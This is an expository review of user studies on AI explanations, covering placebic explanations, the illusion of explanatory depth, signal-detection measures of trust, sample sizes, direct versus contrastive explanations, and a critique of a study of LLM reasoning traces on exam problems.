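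The empty sentences may have affected choices as well. The app recommended salad for lunch, and four of the ten people given empty explanations chose it, as did four of the ten given real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations did. Because the groups were so small, the researchers described the results without testing them statistically, and all the participants had a background in IT. So the study can't establish that empty explanations work as well as real ones. But it gives a good reason to include a placebic group, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content of an explanation or just to its presence.

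Explanations can also distort people's estimates of how accurate a system is. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

### Felt understanding and tested understanding

People generally overestimate how well they understand complex things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They lower their estimates when they have to use that understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who read explanations of an AI system.

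The system predicted how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with colours showing how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers ran one study with a supervisor present and another online. In both, they repeatedly asked participants to rate their understanding of the system from 1 to 7.

| When participants gave the rating | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
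|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many predictions they had got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings by 0.42 points, and the test results then lowered them by about one point, to below where they started. Participants correctly answered an average of 2.85 of the eight prediction questions in the supervised study and 2.66 online. Guessing would have produced 1.86, so they had learned something, but much less than they thought.

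Some of this overconfidence was there before the explanations, since the online group already rated its understanding above the middle of the scale before seeing any. No group took the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved the predictions. Still, a single rating collected straight after an explanation would have recorded only the increase. Researchers who want a more realistic rating should ask for it after a test.

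Prediction tests also have problems. For the heating advice, a tester might change one score and ask the household which system the assistant would now recommend. This checks whether the household understands how the assistant weighs its criteria, but not whether they would notice a wrong score.

In a second experiment, Buçinca and colleagues told participants each plate's true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer. Participants were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but would have scored about 75% if they had always assumed the AI would be right. The scores also didn't indicate that the similar plates would help people more when the advice was wrong, and participants in this experiment preferred the similar plates. The researchers think the two experiments differed because a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making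 a decision can ignore it.

To find out whether users have learned the task, researchers can test them on some cases, let them practise with the system and its explanations, and then test them on new cases without it. Comparing them with a group that practises without explanations shows how much of the improvement comes from practice alone. Scores achieved with the system can't replace the second test, because people can do well by copying its advice. In the food experiment, participants answered 46% of the questions correctly without any AI and 74% with advice and explanations, but they would have got 75% by copying the advice every time.

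Good performance doesn't prove understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well, although their understanding of it was limited or wrong.

Time taken is easy to record but hard to interpret, because someone who takes a long time may be checking carefully or confused. Chromik's supervised participants explored the explanations for an average of 9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for online participants, but answered only slightly more questions correctly. Time matters most when two explanations lead to equally good decisions, because the quicker one is then better for users.

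### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should increase trust only where trust is justified. To test this, researchers show participants a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. Two simple measures summarise the results:

- Accuracy is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected, divided by the number of all answers.
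- False trust is the number of wrong answers accepted, divided by the number of all answers accepted.

Some papers use machine learning terms instead. "Precision" is 100% minus false trust, and "recall" is the share of right answers that users accept.

Accuracy and false trust both depend on how well users can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how willing they are to accept answers in general, so neither measure separates the two. For example, Palod and colleagues point out that people can keep their false trust low by rejecting nearly every answer. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately. It assumes that every answer seems convincing to some degree and that the user accepts it if it passes a personal threshold. It also assumes that right answers seem more convincing on average, though some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones.

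Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The leaning towards acceptance shows how low the user's threshold is. The formulas are:

- d-prime = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)
- leaning = half of the sum of the same two z-values

Here, z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A d-prime of 0 means that users can't tell right from wrong at all. A positive leaning means that they tend to accept, and a negative one that they tend to reject. (Textbooks usually reverse the sign of the leaning and call it the criterion.)

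Suppose researchers test two modes of explanation, A and B, each with 100 right and 100 wrong answers. With mode A, users accept 80 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so d-prime is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. With mode B, they accept 68 right answers and 44 wrong ones, so d-prime is 0.47 − (−0.15) = 0.62.

| Measure | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 44 |
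| Accuracy | 60% | 62% |
| False trust | 43% | 39% |
| Sensitivity (d-prime) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Leaning towards acceptance | 0.55 | 0.16 |

Users separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both modes. The main difference is that they accept more answers with mode A, so someone who looked only at false trust might wrongly conclude that mode B helps users find mistakes. If users were as strict with mode A as they are with mode B, they would accept about 67 right answers and 45 wrong ones, almost the same as with mode B. A warning next to the answer might make them that strict without any change to the explanation.

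For comparison, participants in the exam-question study who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Their d-prime was about 0.16, so they could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can't calculate d-prime for someone who accepts every right answer, because z is infinite at 100%. This happens easily when each person sees only four right answers, so researchers have to combine several people's judgments or apply a correction.

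### What each mistake costs

Which mode is better depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. Suppose it is k times as bad. With Mode A, users reject 20 right answers and accept 60 wrong ones, so the total harm is 20 + 60k. With Mode B, they reject 32 right answers and accept 44 wrong ones, so the total is 32 + 44k. The totals are equal when k is 0.75, and Mode B is better when k is higher.

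| Cost of accepting a wrong answer (k) | Total cost of mode A | Total cost of mode B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 65 |
| 1 | 80 | 76 |
| 5 | 320 | 252 |

A household seeking heating advice should prefer mode B, because accepting bad advice may leave it with the wrong system for years, while rejecting good advice may only mean paying for a second opinion. Mode A could be better for a tool that suggests search terms, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds and a good one could save an afternoon.

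Which mode is better also depends on how often the system is right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right and users accept the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, accuracy is 76% with mode A and 67% with mode B. Mode B is then better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 6.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The d-prime values stay the same, but an accuracy ranking from an experiment in which half of the answers were wrong may reverse in ordinary use.

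Researchers often weight the two kinds of mistake without discussing the choice. Palod and colleagues paid participants $0.25 for each correct judgment, so either kind of mistake cost participants the same amount. The paper also reports F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and F0.5, which gives precision more weight. In the invented case, mode A scores higher on F1 (0.67 to 0.64) and mode B scores higher on F0.5 (0.62 to 0.61). It is clearer to state a weight for each kind of mistake and calculate the weighted totals.

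### Designing a fair comparison

Research on explanations has produced many more systems than evaluations. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020), based on a 2016 search, classed 190 of 217 studies as presenting a technique or a tool and only 22 as evaluating or comparing explanations. Mueller and colleagues recommend that researchers report their participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions in full, as experimental psychologists do. Readers of such a report should check the following points.

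1. Did one group see the answer without an explanation? In the food experiment, participants answered 68% of the questions correctly with advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. Without the advice-only group, the whole improvement from 46% might have looked like an effect of the explanations. *Trust Me on This* (2026) used another solution. Participants compared two AI responses, then judged the same pair again with explanations added. This shows how each person's judgment changed, though some people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.
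2. Were the explanations equally long? An overview is naturally shorter than a direct explanation, so a comparison of typical examples tests length as well as mode. Length alone can make people more confident, as Steyvers and colleagues found. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites an experiment in which more complex explanations made people less satisfied. Researchers can test each mode at its usual length and again at a matched length.
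3. Did the contrastive explanation use a foil that participants had in mind? If not, a poor result may be the fault of the foil and not of the contrastive mode.
4. Were there enough wrong answers? Only a quarter of the advice in the food experiment was wrong, so the large difference in how often people caught mistakes almost disappeared from overall accuracy, which was about 73% with ingredient lists and 74% with similar plates. A test with many wrong answers measures this better, but it may also make participants more suspicious than ordinary users.
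5. Could participants check the answers themselves? Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates and gave them very difficult entrance exam questions, so that most would have to rely on the explanation. Even so, participants who saw no explanation judged 80% of answers correctly when they said they knew the solution, and 47% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. Results from people who can't check an answer may not apply to those who can.
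6. Did the method change how participants behaved? When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the food task, eight preferred the similar plates, although most participants in the online version had preferred the lists. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people examine them more carefully.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

Small studies can easily miss differences of the size that explanations tend to make. Suppose that accuracy is really 60% with one explanation and 54% with another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (the power of the study) and accept a 5% chance of finding one where none exists (the significance level). On the bell curve, these choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is then:

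n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.46) ÷ (0.60 − 0.54)² ≈ 1,064

That is about 1,100 per group, with a small margin for safety. Palod and colleagues had 200 judgments per group, and their groups' accuracy ranged from 54% to 60%. With 200 independent judgments per group, researchers would detect a real six-point difference between two groups less than a quarter of the time. They could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

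The 200 judgments were not independent, because 25 people each judged eight answers, and a trusting person is likely to accept most of them. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between judgments by the same person. If m is 8 and r is 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs about 1,870 judgments, or 234 people.

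Researchers usually need fewer participants if each one uses every mode, because differences between individuals then matter less. But this doesn't work well for measuring learning, since what people learn from one explanation carries over to the next.

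## Choosing a mode for users who want to understand or learn

Users want to understand an assistant's reasoning for different purposes. A household buying a heating system needs to get one decision right. A trainee heating adviser will make the same kind of decision for hundreds of households and should eventually manage without the assistant. An engineer who maintains the assistant wants to know what it will recommend when the scores change. Researchers who compare direct and contrastive explanations have rarely separated these aims, and their results conflict. In one experiment, people learned more from contrastive explanations than from direct ones. In another, people took longer to use contrastive explanations, and in a survey of nearly 700 people, direct explanations ranked highest overall. None of these three studies included an overview, so they only help with choosing between direct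 and contrastive explanations.

### Learning to choose exercises

Buçinca and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of explanation, or none. They recruited 800 adults in the US for their exercise task and analysed the results of 628. Each participant chose exercises for five fictional people alone, then for 14 more with whatever help their group received, and finally for another five alone. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time. There were five groups:

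- No AI: participants simply practised.
- Direct: the AI recommended an exercise and explained how it suited the person's fitness, goals and preferences.
- Predicted foil: the AI contrasted its recommendation with an exercise that "many people" would choose.
- Random foil: the layout was the same, but the program picked the foil at random.
- Own foil: participants chose an exercise first, and the AI then contrasted its recommendation with their choice.

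| Group | Correct answers in the last five cases | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Direct | 39% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Own foil | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

The researchers adjusted these figures for participants' scores on the first five cases. Only the predicted foil led to significantly more learning than the direct explanation. Its advantage was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), so the true benefit could be anything from slight to moderate. Even the best group got fewer than half of the cases right, compared with the 14% expected from guessing.

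All three contrastive groups scored significantly higher than the group without AI. The direct group did not, once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Comparisons with the group without AI slightly favour the AI groups, because the researchers removed people from the AI groups if they scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time. Comparisons among the AI groups don't have this problem.

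Most of the benefit of contrast seems to come from addressing a mistake that people are likely to make, rather than from comparison itself. The group with random foils scored only two points higher than the direct group, and the group with predicted foils scored another six points higher. This evidence is only suggestive, since the six-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The gap might be wider in other tasks. Buçinca and colleagues point out that any of the seven exercises meets some of a person's needs, so even a random one was worth considering, whereas a random medical treatment would often be useless or harmful.

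In this task, asking participants to choose first and using their choices as foils did not detectably improve learning, even though the system no longer had to guess the foils. This group's 43% was not significantly different from the 47% with predicted foils or the 39% with direct explanations. One possible reason is that participants who had already chosen the recommended exercise received a direct explanation rather than a contrastive one. The group also felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than people who saw the contrast before choosing. The researchers had expected this worse experience because an AI that criticises each decision can seem like a micromanager.

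Contrast had no clear effect on decisions made with the AI's help. Participants chose the right exercise 56% of the time with predicted foils and 58% with direct explanations. Both groups did better than people without AI, who scored 31%, but worse than the 71.4% they would have scored by copying every recommendation. When the AI was wrong, participants in the AI groups were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who faced the same cases without it. The predicted foil was unlikely to help in those cases because it was an even worse choice than the recommendation.

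With predicted foils, participants who scored high on actively open-minded thinking later got 52% of the cases right, compared with 42% for those who scored low. They had answered seven questions before the task about this habit of weighing new evidence and other people's opinions against one's own beliefs. With random foils, the gap was smaller (46% and 42%) and only borderline significant. The low scorers' 42% is slightly above the direct group's average of 39%, although a fair comparison would use low scorers from both groups. How much participants enjoyed hard thinking made no significant difference to what they learned from contrast.

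Participants did the final cases immediately after the practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted a week. The task also suits learning unusually well, because a participant who learns that Pilates improves flexibility can use that fact in later cases. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in a task such as hiring, which has fewer reusable facts.

### Judging a pancake robot and a rescue drone

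Winikoff tested explanations from his filtering method on people who only had to judge a system, not learn a skill. He received 161 responses to an online survey and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and another saw none, with about 35 people in each.

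Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the contrastive group's median was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The full group's medians were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which is for the robot and which is for the drone. People who saw no explanation were in between, with medians of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and did not differ significantly from either other group.

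Contrastive explanations may have raised trust a little, but full explanations may equally have lowered it. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off, and mentions an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. A full explanation also gives readers more reasons to disagree with, which would also lower trust.

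At the end of the survey, all participants saw both kinds of explanation for each action and chose between them. They preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. They had no significant preference in the remaining two, though in one of these they split into two opposing groups. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly between the full and contrastive groups in any scenario. The contrastive group reported better understanding in one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04), but six independent tests would produce at least one result like this about a quarter of the time even if there were no real difference.

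Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so higher trust in them was probably deserved. But participants never saw an untrustworthy system, so the results fit equally well with the possibility that contrastive explanations make any system seem more trustworthy. To show that contrast supports appropriate trust, a researcher would have to include an untrustworthy system, such as a robot that flips its pancakes too early, and find that people trusted it less. In the exercise experiment, where the AI did make mistakes, people followed wrong advice just as often with the predicted foil as with a direct explanation.

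### Predicting an agent in a maze

Contrastive explanations are usually shorter, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the contrast or to the length. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) varied the two separately in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The researchers wanted to know which kind of explanation best helps people predict what an agent will do.

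Participants had to predict the agent's next move in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. They saw the maze with the agent's position marked, next to a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the agent's coordinates and the obstacles around it. In the direct version, each path through the tree ended in an action, such as "move up". In the contrastive version, some paths ended in "same as Alice". Alice was an imaginary player whose rule participants had memorised: move up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if something is in the way.

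A small tree had four or five endings and a large one had nine or ten. The researchers tested every combination of sizes, and each participant used both versions. They excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can read a decision tree fairly comfortably.

| Size of each tree | Speed | Rated difficulty | Correct with direct | Correct with contrastive |
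|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference | Direct easier | 86% | 80% |
| Direct small, contrastive large | Direct faster | Direct easier | 83% | 72% |
| Direct large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Both large | Direct faster | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The contrastive version was never significantly better on any measure, even when it was about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind took extra effort. Halfway through, 98% of people answered a question about the rule correctly, so they hadn't forgotten it.

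This contrast is unusual because the tree shows only where the agent's behaviour differs from Alice's, without giving reasons for it. A similar explanation of the heating assistant would be "it works like last year's version, except that noise now has a weight of 0.1". An engineer who had worked with last year's version for months would probably understand this faster than a full description, but someone who had just memorised last year's weights might not. Narayanan and colleagues also expect contrast to compare more favourably when a policy's full description is too large to take in. They limited their trees to sizes that would fit on a screen.

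Contrastive explanations may work better when people have to compare agents. Narayanan and colleagues cite work by Amitai and Amir, who found that people picked the better of two agents more effectively from an explanation of how the agents differed than from a complete summary of each. Readers need only the difference for this task, so they don't have to reconstruct one agent's behaviour from the other's.

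### Ranking explanations of everyday decisions

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked people which explanations they would want if an AI system had made a decision about them. Of 839 people who took part, 698 remained in the analysis. Each read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a driving app's warning of a late arrival, a reassuring or worrying medical diagnosis, or a welcome or unwelcome set of film recommendations. They then ranked six explanations of the decision. For the refused loan, these were roughly as follows:

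| Style | Explanation of the refused loan |
|---|---|
| Complete | All the relevant facts about the applicant, including credit score, savings and lack of income |
| Counterfactual | You would have got the loan with a job and an income above $40,000 |
| Contrast with another person | You have no job or income, while a customer who got a loan had both |
| Contrast with the past | Two years ago you had a job and got a loan, but now you have no income |
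| Similar case in brief | The few differences between you and the most similar customer who was refused |
| Similar case in full | All the relevant facts about that customer |

Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest for being sufficiently detailed, understandable, trustworthy and useful, and liked it best. They found the important information harder to pick out than in most of the other explanations, but still felt that the complete one helped them most to understand the decision. The brief similar case came last on every measure.

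The results varied by scenario. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with another customer were the most popular. Both cite something the applicant lacked that many participants already believed was decisive. One wrote, "Income matters." For the late arrival, a contrast with the usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation, as did a contrast with a healthier person for the worrying diagnosis. In their discussion, Ahn and colleagues say contrast was less effective in cases such as urgent situations and win-or-lose decisions, but their results for the driving app and the loan suggest the opposite.

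In their comments, 77 participants disagreed about what an AI system should compare them with. Thirteen disliked every kind of comparison, and 14 disliked comparisons with other people. But 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves, and six liked comparisons with people who had received the opposite outcome. Some objectors thought that everyone's circumstances are different and that the AI might not consider all the relevant ones. These groups are too small to show how common each opinion is, but given the disagreement, any one kind of comparison is unlikely to please everybody.

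In philosophical terms, most of these contrasts are between cases or over time. A contrast between two heating systems compares options within the same case, but none of the loan explanations does this, for example by comparing the refusal with a smaller loan. The study is therefore better evidence about comparing people than about comparing options. It also collected only rankings and comments, so it can't show which explanation people understood best.

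### Why-not answers and questions of blame

An older experiment, reported in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009), did test understanding. More than 200 participants saw examples of a system acting on information the user hadn't deliberately entered, together with automatically generated explanations, and then answered questions about it. Explanations of why the system had behaved as it did led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. Explanations of why it had not behaved in some other way led to lower understanding, although participants still performed adequately.

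This is evidence for direct explanations, but it supports fewer conclusions about contrastive ones than the title might suggest, because a why-not answer is only half of a contrastive explanation. Lim and colleagues' results are a good reason to include the other half, which explains the fact.

Contrastive explanations may be more useful when people want to know who was at fault. Winikoff summarises a study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, which gave some participants contrastive explanations and others "why" explanations. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their understanding, but the contrastive group was significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This result is plausible because blame usually depends on what the driver or vehicle could have done instead. For example, an investigator needs to know not only that the car braked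 because it detected a cyclist, but also why it braked rather than changing lanes.

### Whether length explains the disagreement

The exercise experiment provides some evidence that brevity is not the main benefit of contrastive explanations, even though shorter explanations take less effort to read. Explanations with random foils had the same layout as those with predicted foils and also listed only the differences, but they taught people hardly more than the direct explanations did.

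The maze experiment is the only one of these studies that compared direct and contrastive explanations of the same size. When both trees were large, people were faster with the direct one. When the contrastive tree was smaller, they were only as fast with it as with the direct one. So length clearly mattered, but the contrast itself also slowed people down.

People don't always prefer less text, either. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, showed 100 people explanations of a robot's route across a map. One listed every move, and another listed only the moves at critical points, where a different choice would have made the route worse. Of the participants, 57.7% liked the full list best and 26.3% the selective one. People also felt they understood the full list better, although it took them longer. Length may also have helped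 the complete explanation in the survey by Ahn and colleagues, where it was one of the two longest. But the full similar case was long too, and it came second to last for trust and usefulness, so length alone doesn't make an explanation popular.

The longest text in the study by Chen and colleagues is a direct explanation of selected steps, although it is called a "contrastive explanation". It combines several kinds of reason without naming another move (for example, "it leads to the shortest route"), so the study is not direct evidence about contrast. According to the abstract, this text improved understanding, but in the results section the researchers report that it did not do so as they had expected.

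### Whether the wrong foil explains it

A contrast with an alternative that the user never considered doesn't answer a question they had. Much of the evidence fits this account. Contrast worked in the exercise experiment, where the foil was a likely human mistake, but never helped in the maze, where participants had to memorise Alice's rule for the experiment. In the survey by Ahn and colleagues, several people objected to comparisons with strangers. Winikoff's pancake scenario, where the foil was throwing the pancake, is another example.

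The account also fits a study by Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, in which clinicians wanted a decision aid to compare its suggestions with existing standards of care. A clinician who knows those standards already has them in mind as the foil.

Participants learned no more from foils based on their own choices than from predicted foils, even though only their own choices were certain to match what they were thinking. Irritation at being corrected may have cancelled out the benefit of a better foil, or the direct explanations that some participants received may have diluted it. A common mistake may also teach people more than their own latest guess, because it prepares them for later cases. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a researcher could by recording people's choices privately, then showing some of them a contrast with their own choice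 and others a contrast with a different one, without telling either group where the foil came from.

So the wrong foil explains the disagreement better than length does, but most of the evidence comes from interpreting results after the fact. The one direct comparison, between predicted and random foils, narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Whether ratings explain it

Some of these studies measured what people could do, and others measured what they thought of the explanations. This difference might account for the conflicting results if contrastive explanations helped performance but people didn't like them.

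| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Later choices without AI | Contrast better with a predicted foil |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Speed in predicting the agent | Direct faster or no difference |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Understanding | No significant difference |
| Omeiza and colleagues | Assigning accountability | Contrast better |
| Winikoff | Trust | Contrast higher |
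| Winikoff | Preference | Depended on the scenario |
| Ahn and colleagues | Rankings | Direct highest overall |

The table doesn't show such a pattern. Contrastive explanations have mixed results both on performance and in people's opinions, so ratings can't be the whole reason for the disagreement.

Self-reports are still a poor guide to learning. In the exercise experiment, people learned more with predicted foils than with direct explanations but felt about equally competent with both, so a developer who only asked how competent they felt would have missed the difference. Across the AI groups, there was no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. People who enjoyed the task more even learned very slightly less (r = −0.09), though this correlation is too weak to matter in practice.

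Reported preferences can also come from a different comparison than the one a reader needs. Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, reports that participants preferred text explanations, "especially contrastive explanations", of a robot's mistake in folding a shirt. The study had 120 participants in three groups, and each group saw only one kind of explanation, presented as text, icons or a chart. Participants could therefore compare formats, but not contrastive explanations with direct ones.

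The performance results may depend on what people had to learn. In the exercise experiment, they had to learn a fact about the world, namely which exercise suits which person. A contrast with a common mistake corrected something they were likely to get wrong, and they didn't need to remember how the AI worked. In the maze, they had to work out how the system behaved, and when an explanation covered only some of its behaviour, they fell back on Alice's rule for the rest. The study by Lim and colleagues also tested knowledge of a system, and direct explanations did better there too. Three experiments with different tasks and participants can't establish this pattern, but all three are consistent with it, and it leads to a usable rule.

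### Which explanation to use for which purpose

The recommendations below follow from these studies, but the evidence for some of them is thin.

| What the user wants | What to provide | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To do the task without the AI later | A contrast with a common mistake, shown before the user decides | One experiment on learning, with a test in the same session |
| To predict what the system will do | A direct explanation, as short as it can be without leaving out cases | The maze experiment, with some support from Lim and colleagues |
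| To choose between two systems | A contrast between them | One study of agents |
| To understand one surprising answer | A contrast with the answer the user expected | The results on foils, mostly interpreted after the fact |
| To find out what to change after a refusal | A counterfactual about something the user can change | Rankings for the refused loan |
| To decide who was at fault | A contrast with what the system could have done instead | One study of driving |
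| To know the reasons in general | A direct explanation | Overall rankings by Ahn and colleagues |

If a user's purpose is unclear, a direct explanation is the safer default because it doesn't require guessing the foil, and users can find a contrast in it themselves. A developer can put a "Compare with" menu beside it for people who expected a different answer. The explanation shouldn't be too long, because Winikoff found that a full explanation can leave people less confident in a system than no explanation at all.

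The household in the heating example would probably benefit most from a direct explanation and a contrast with the system it had expected, because it has little reason to learn how to weigh up heating systems in general. The engineer needs all the weights and the rule for adding up the scores, since a comparison of two systems would cover only one of the cases that might arise.

For the trainee adviser, the company could start by collecting trainees' unaided recommendations and looking for common mistakes. Suppose many of them choose whichever system is cheapest to buy. For the household in the example, the assistant could then show this explanation before the trainee decides:

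> The heat pump scores higher for this household than the gas boiler, which many trainees would recommend because it is cheap to buy. The boiler's lower price and noise are worth 2.1 points, but the heat pump's lower running costs and emissions are worth 3.0.

The trainee should then advise several new households without the assistant's help, including some for whom the cheapest system is the best choice. Otherwise a trainee could do well just by learning to avoid gas boilers, without learning to weigh price against running costs.

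## Choosing a mode for users who must decide whether to trust the answer

Unlike a trainee adviser, who can practise on many cases, a household usually has a single recommendation to accept or reject. Of the experiments on such decisions, the exam-question study by Palod and colleagues covers the most kinds of explanation. Its results are useful, but they contradict several of the researchers' conclusions.

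### Five ways to present an answer

The questions were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE-Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the answers. Each participant saw eight problems and judged whether the model's answer was correct, which it was for four of them. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger set. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw the answers presented in a different way:

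- Answer only: no explanation.
- Reasoning trace: the full text that R1 generated before its answer.
- Reasoning summary: a version of that trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- One-sided explanation: an argument of up to 250 words that the answer is correct. DeepSeek-V3, a different model, wrote it from the question and the answer.
- Dual explanation: up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, also by DeepSeek-V3.

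The trace, the summary and the one-sided explanation are all direct explanations. No group saw an overview limited to one or two reasons, or a contrast with a chosen foil.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | d-prime | Leaning towards acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
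| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for some groups, and 60.4% for both the trace and the dual explanation. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. A higher d-prime means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

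### Conclusions that the figures contradict

In Palod and colleagues' study, false trust was highest when participants saw the answer alone, and all four kinds of explanation lowered it. Yet the researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over that baseline. In a footnote, they attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they recruited the same kind of people for every group, so this doesn't explain why false trust was lower among those who saw explanations.

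They also conclude that traces can make it harder to detect wrong answers, but participants accepted practically the same share of wrong answers with a trace (54.0%) as without one (54.2%). With a trace, participants accepted nearly 15 percentage points more of the right answers. If traces had simply made people more trusting, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too. Only the one-sided explanation raised it, by about four points.

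The paper's main recommendation is the dual explanation, which it describes as the only condition that truly helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace did at least as well by d-prime. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone, though its effect was smaller than the dual explanation's.

The dual group and the answer-only group both accepted 57.3% of answers overall, fairly close to the 50% that were right. The researchers see this rate as another advantage for the dual group, but the answer-only group reached it with a d-prime of only 0.16.

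People who saw the dual explanation differed from those who saw the trace mainly in being stricter about accepting answers. If the trace group had been equally strict, they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly the dual group's rates. The dual explanation may therefore work partly as a warning, and a simple warning could be much shorter.

### How much these groups can show

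The groups are too small for us to rank the modes. Even if every judgment were independent, each d-prime would have a margin of error of about ±0.36, ten times the difference between the trace and the dual explanation. The appendix reports that the dual group was 7.3 points more accurate than the answer-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The counts suggest that the answer-only and dual figures come from 24 people each, not 25.

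Palod and colleagues report two significant differences in people's judgments, from a statistical model that allows for variation between participants and between questions. The odds of a correct judgment were 0.72 times as high with the answer alone as with a dual explanation (interval 0.53 to 0.97). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a dual one (interval 1.11 to 2.70).

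These intervals are surprisingly narrow. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives 0.50 to 1.11 for the first comparison and 0.89 to 2.75 for the second. Both include 1, which would mean no difference. Allowing for variation between people normally widens an interval when each person is in only one group. The two results were also among twelve such comparisons. They justify a larger study, but a developer shouldn't choose a mode based on them.

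### The explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of dual explanations, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces.

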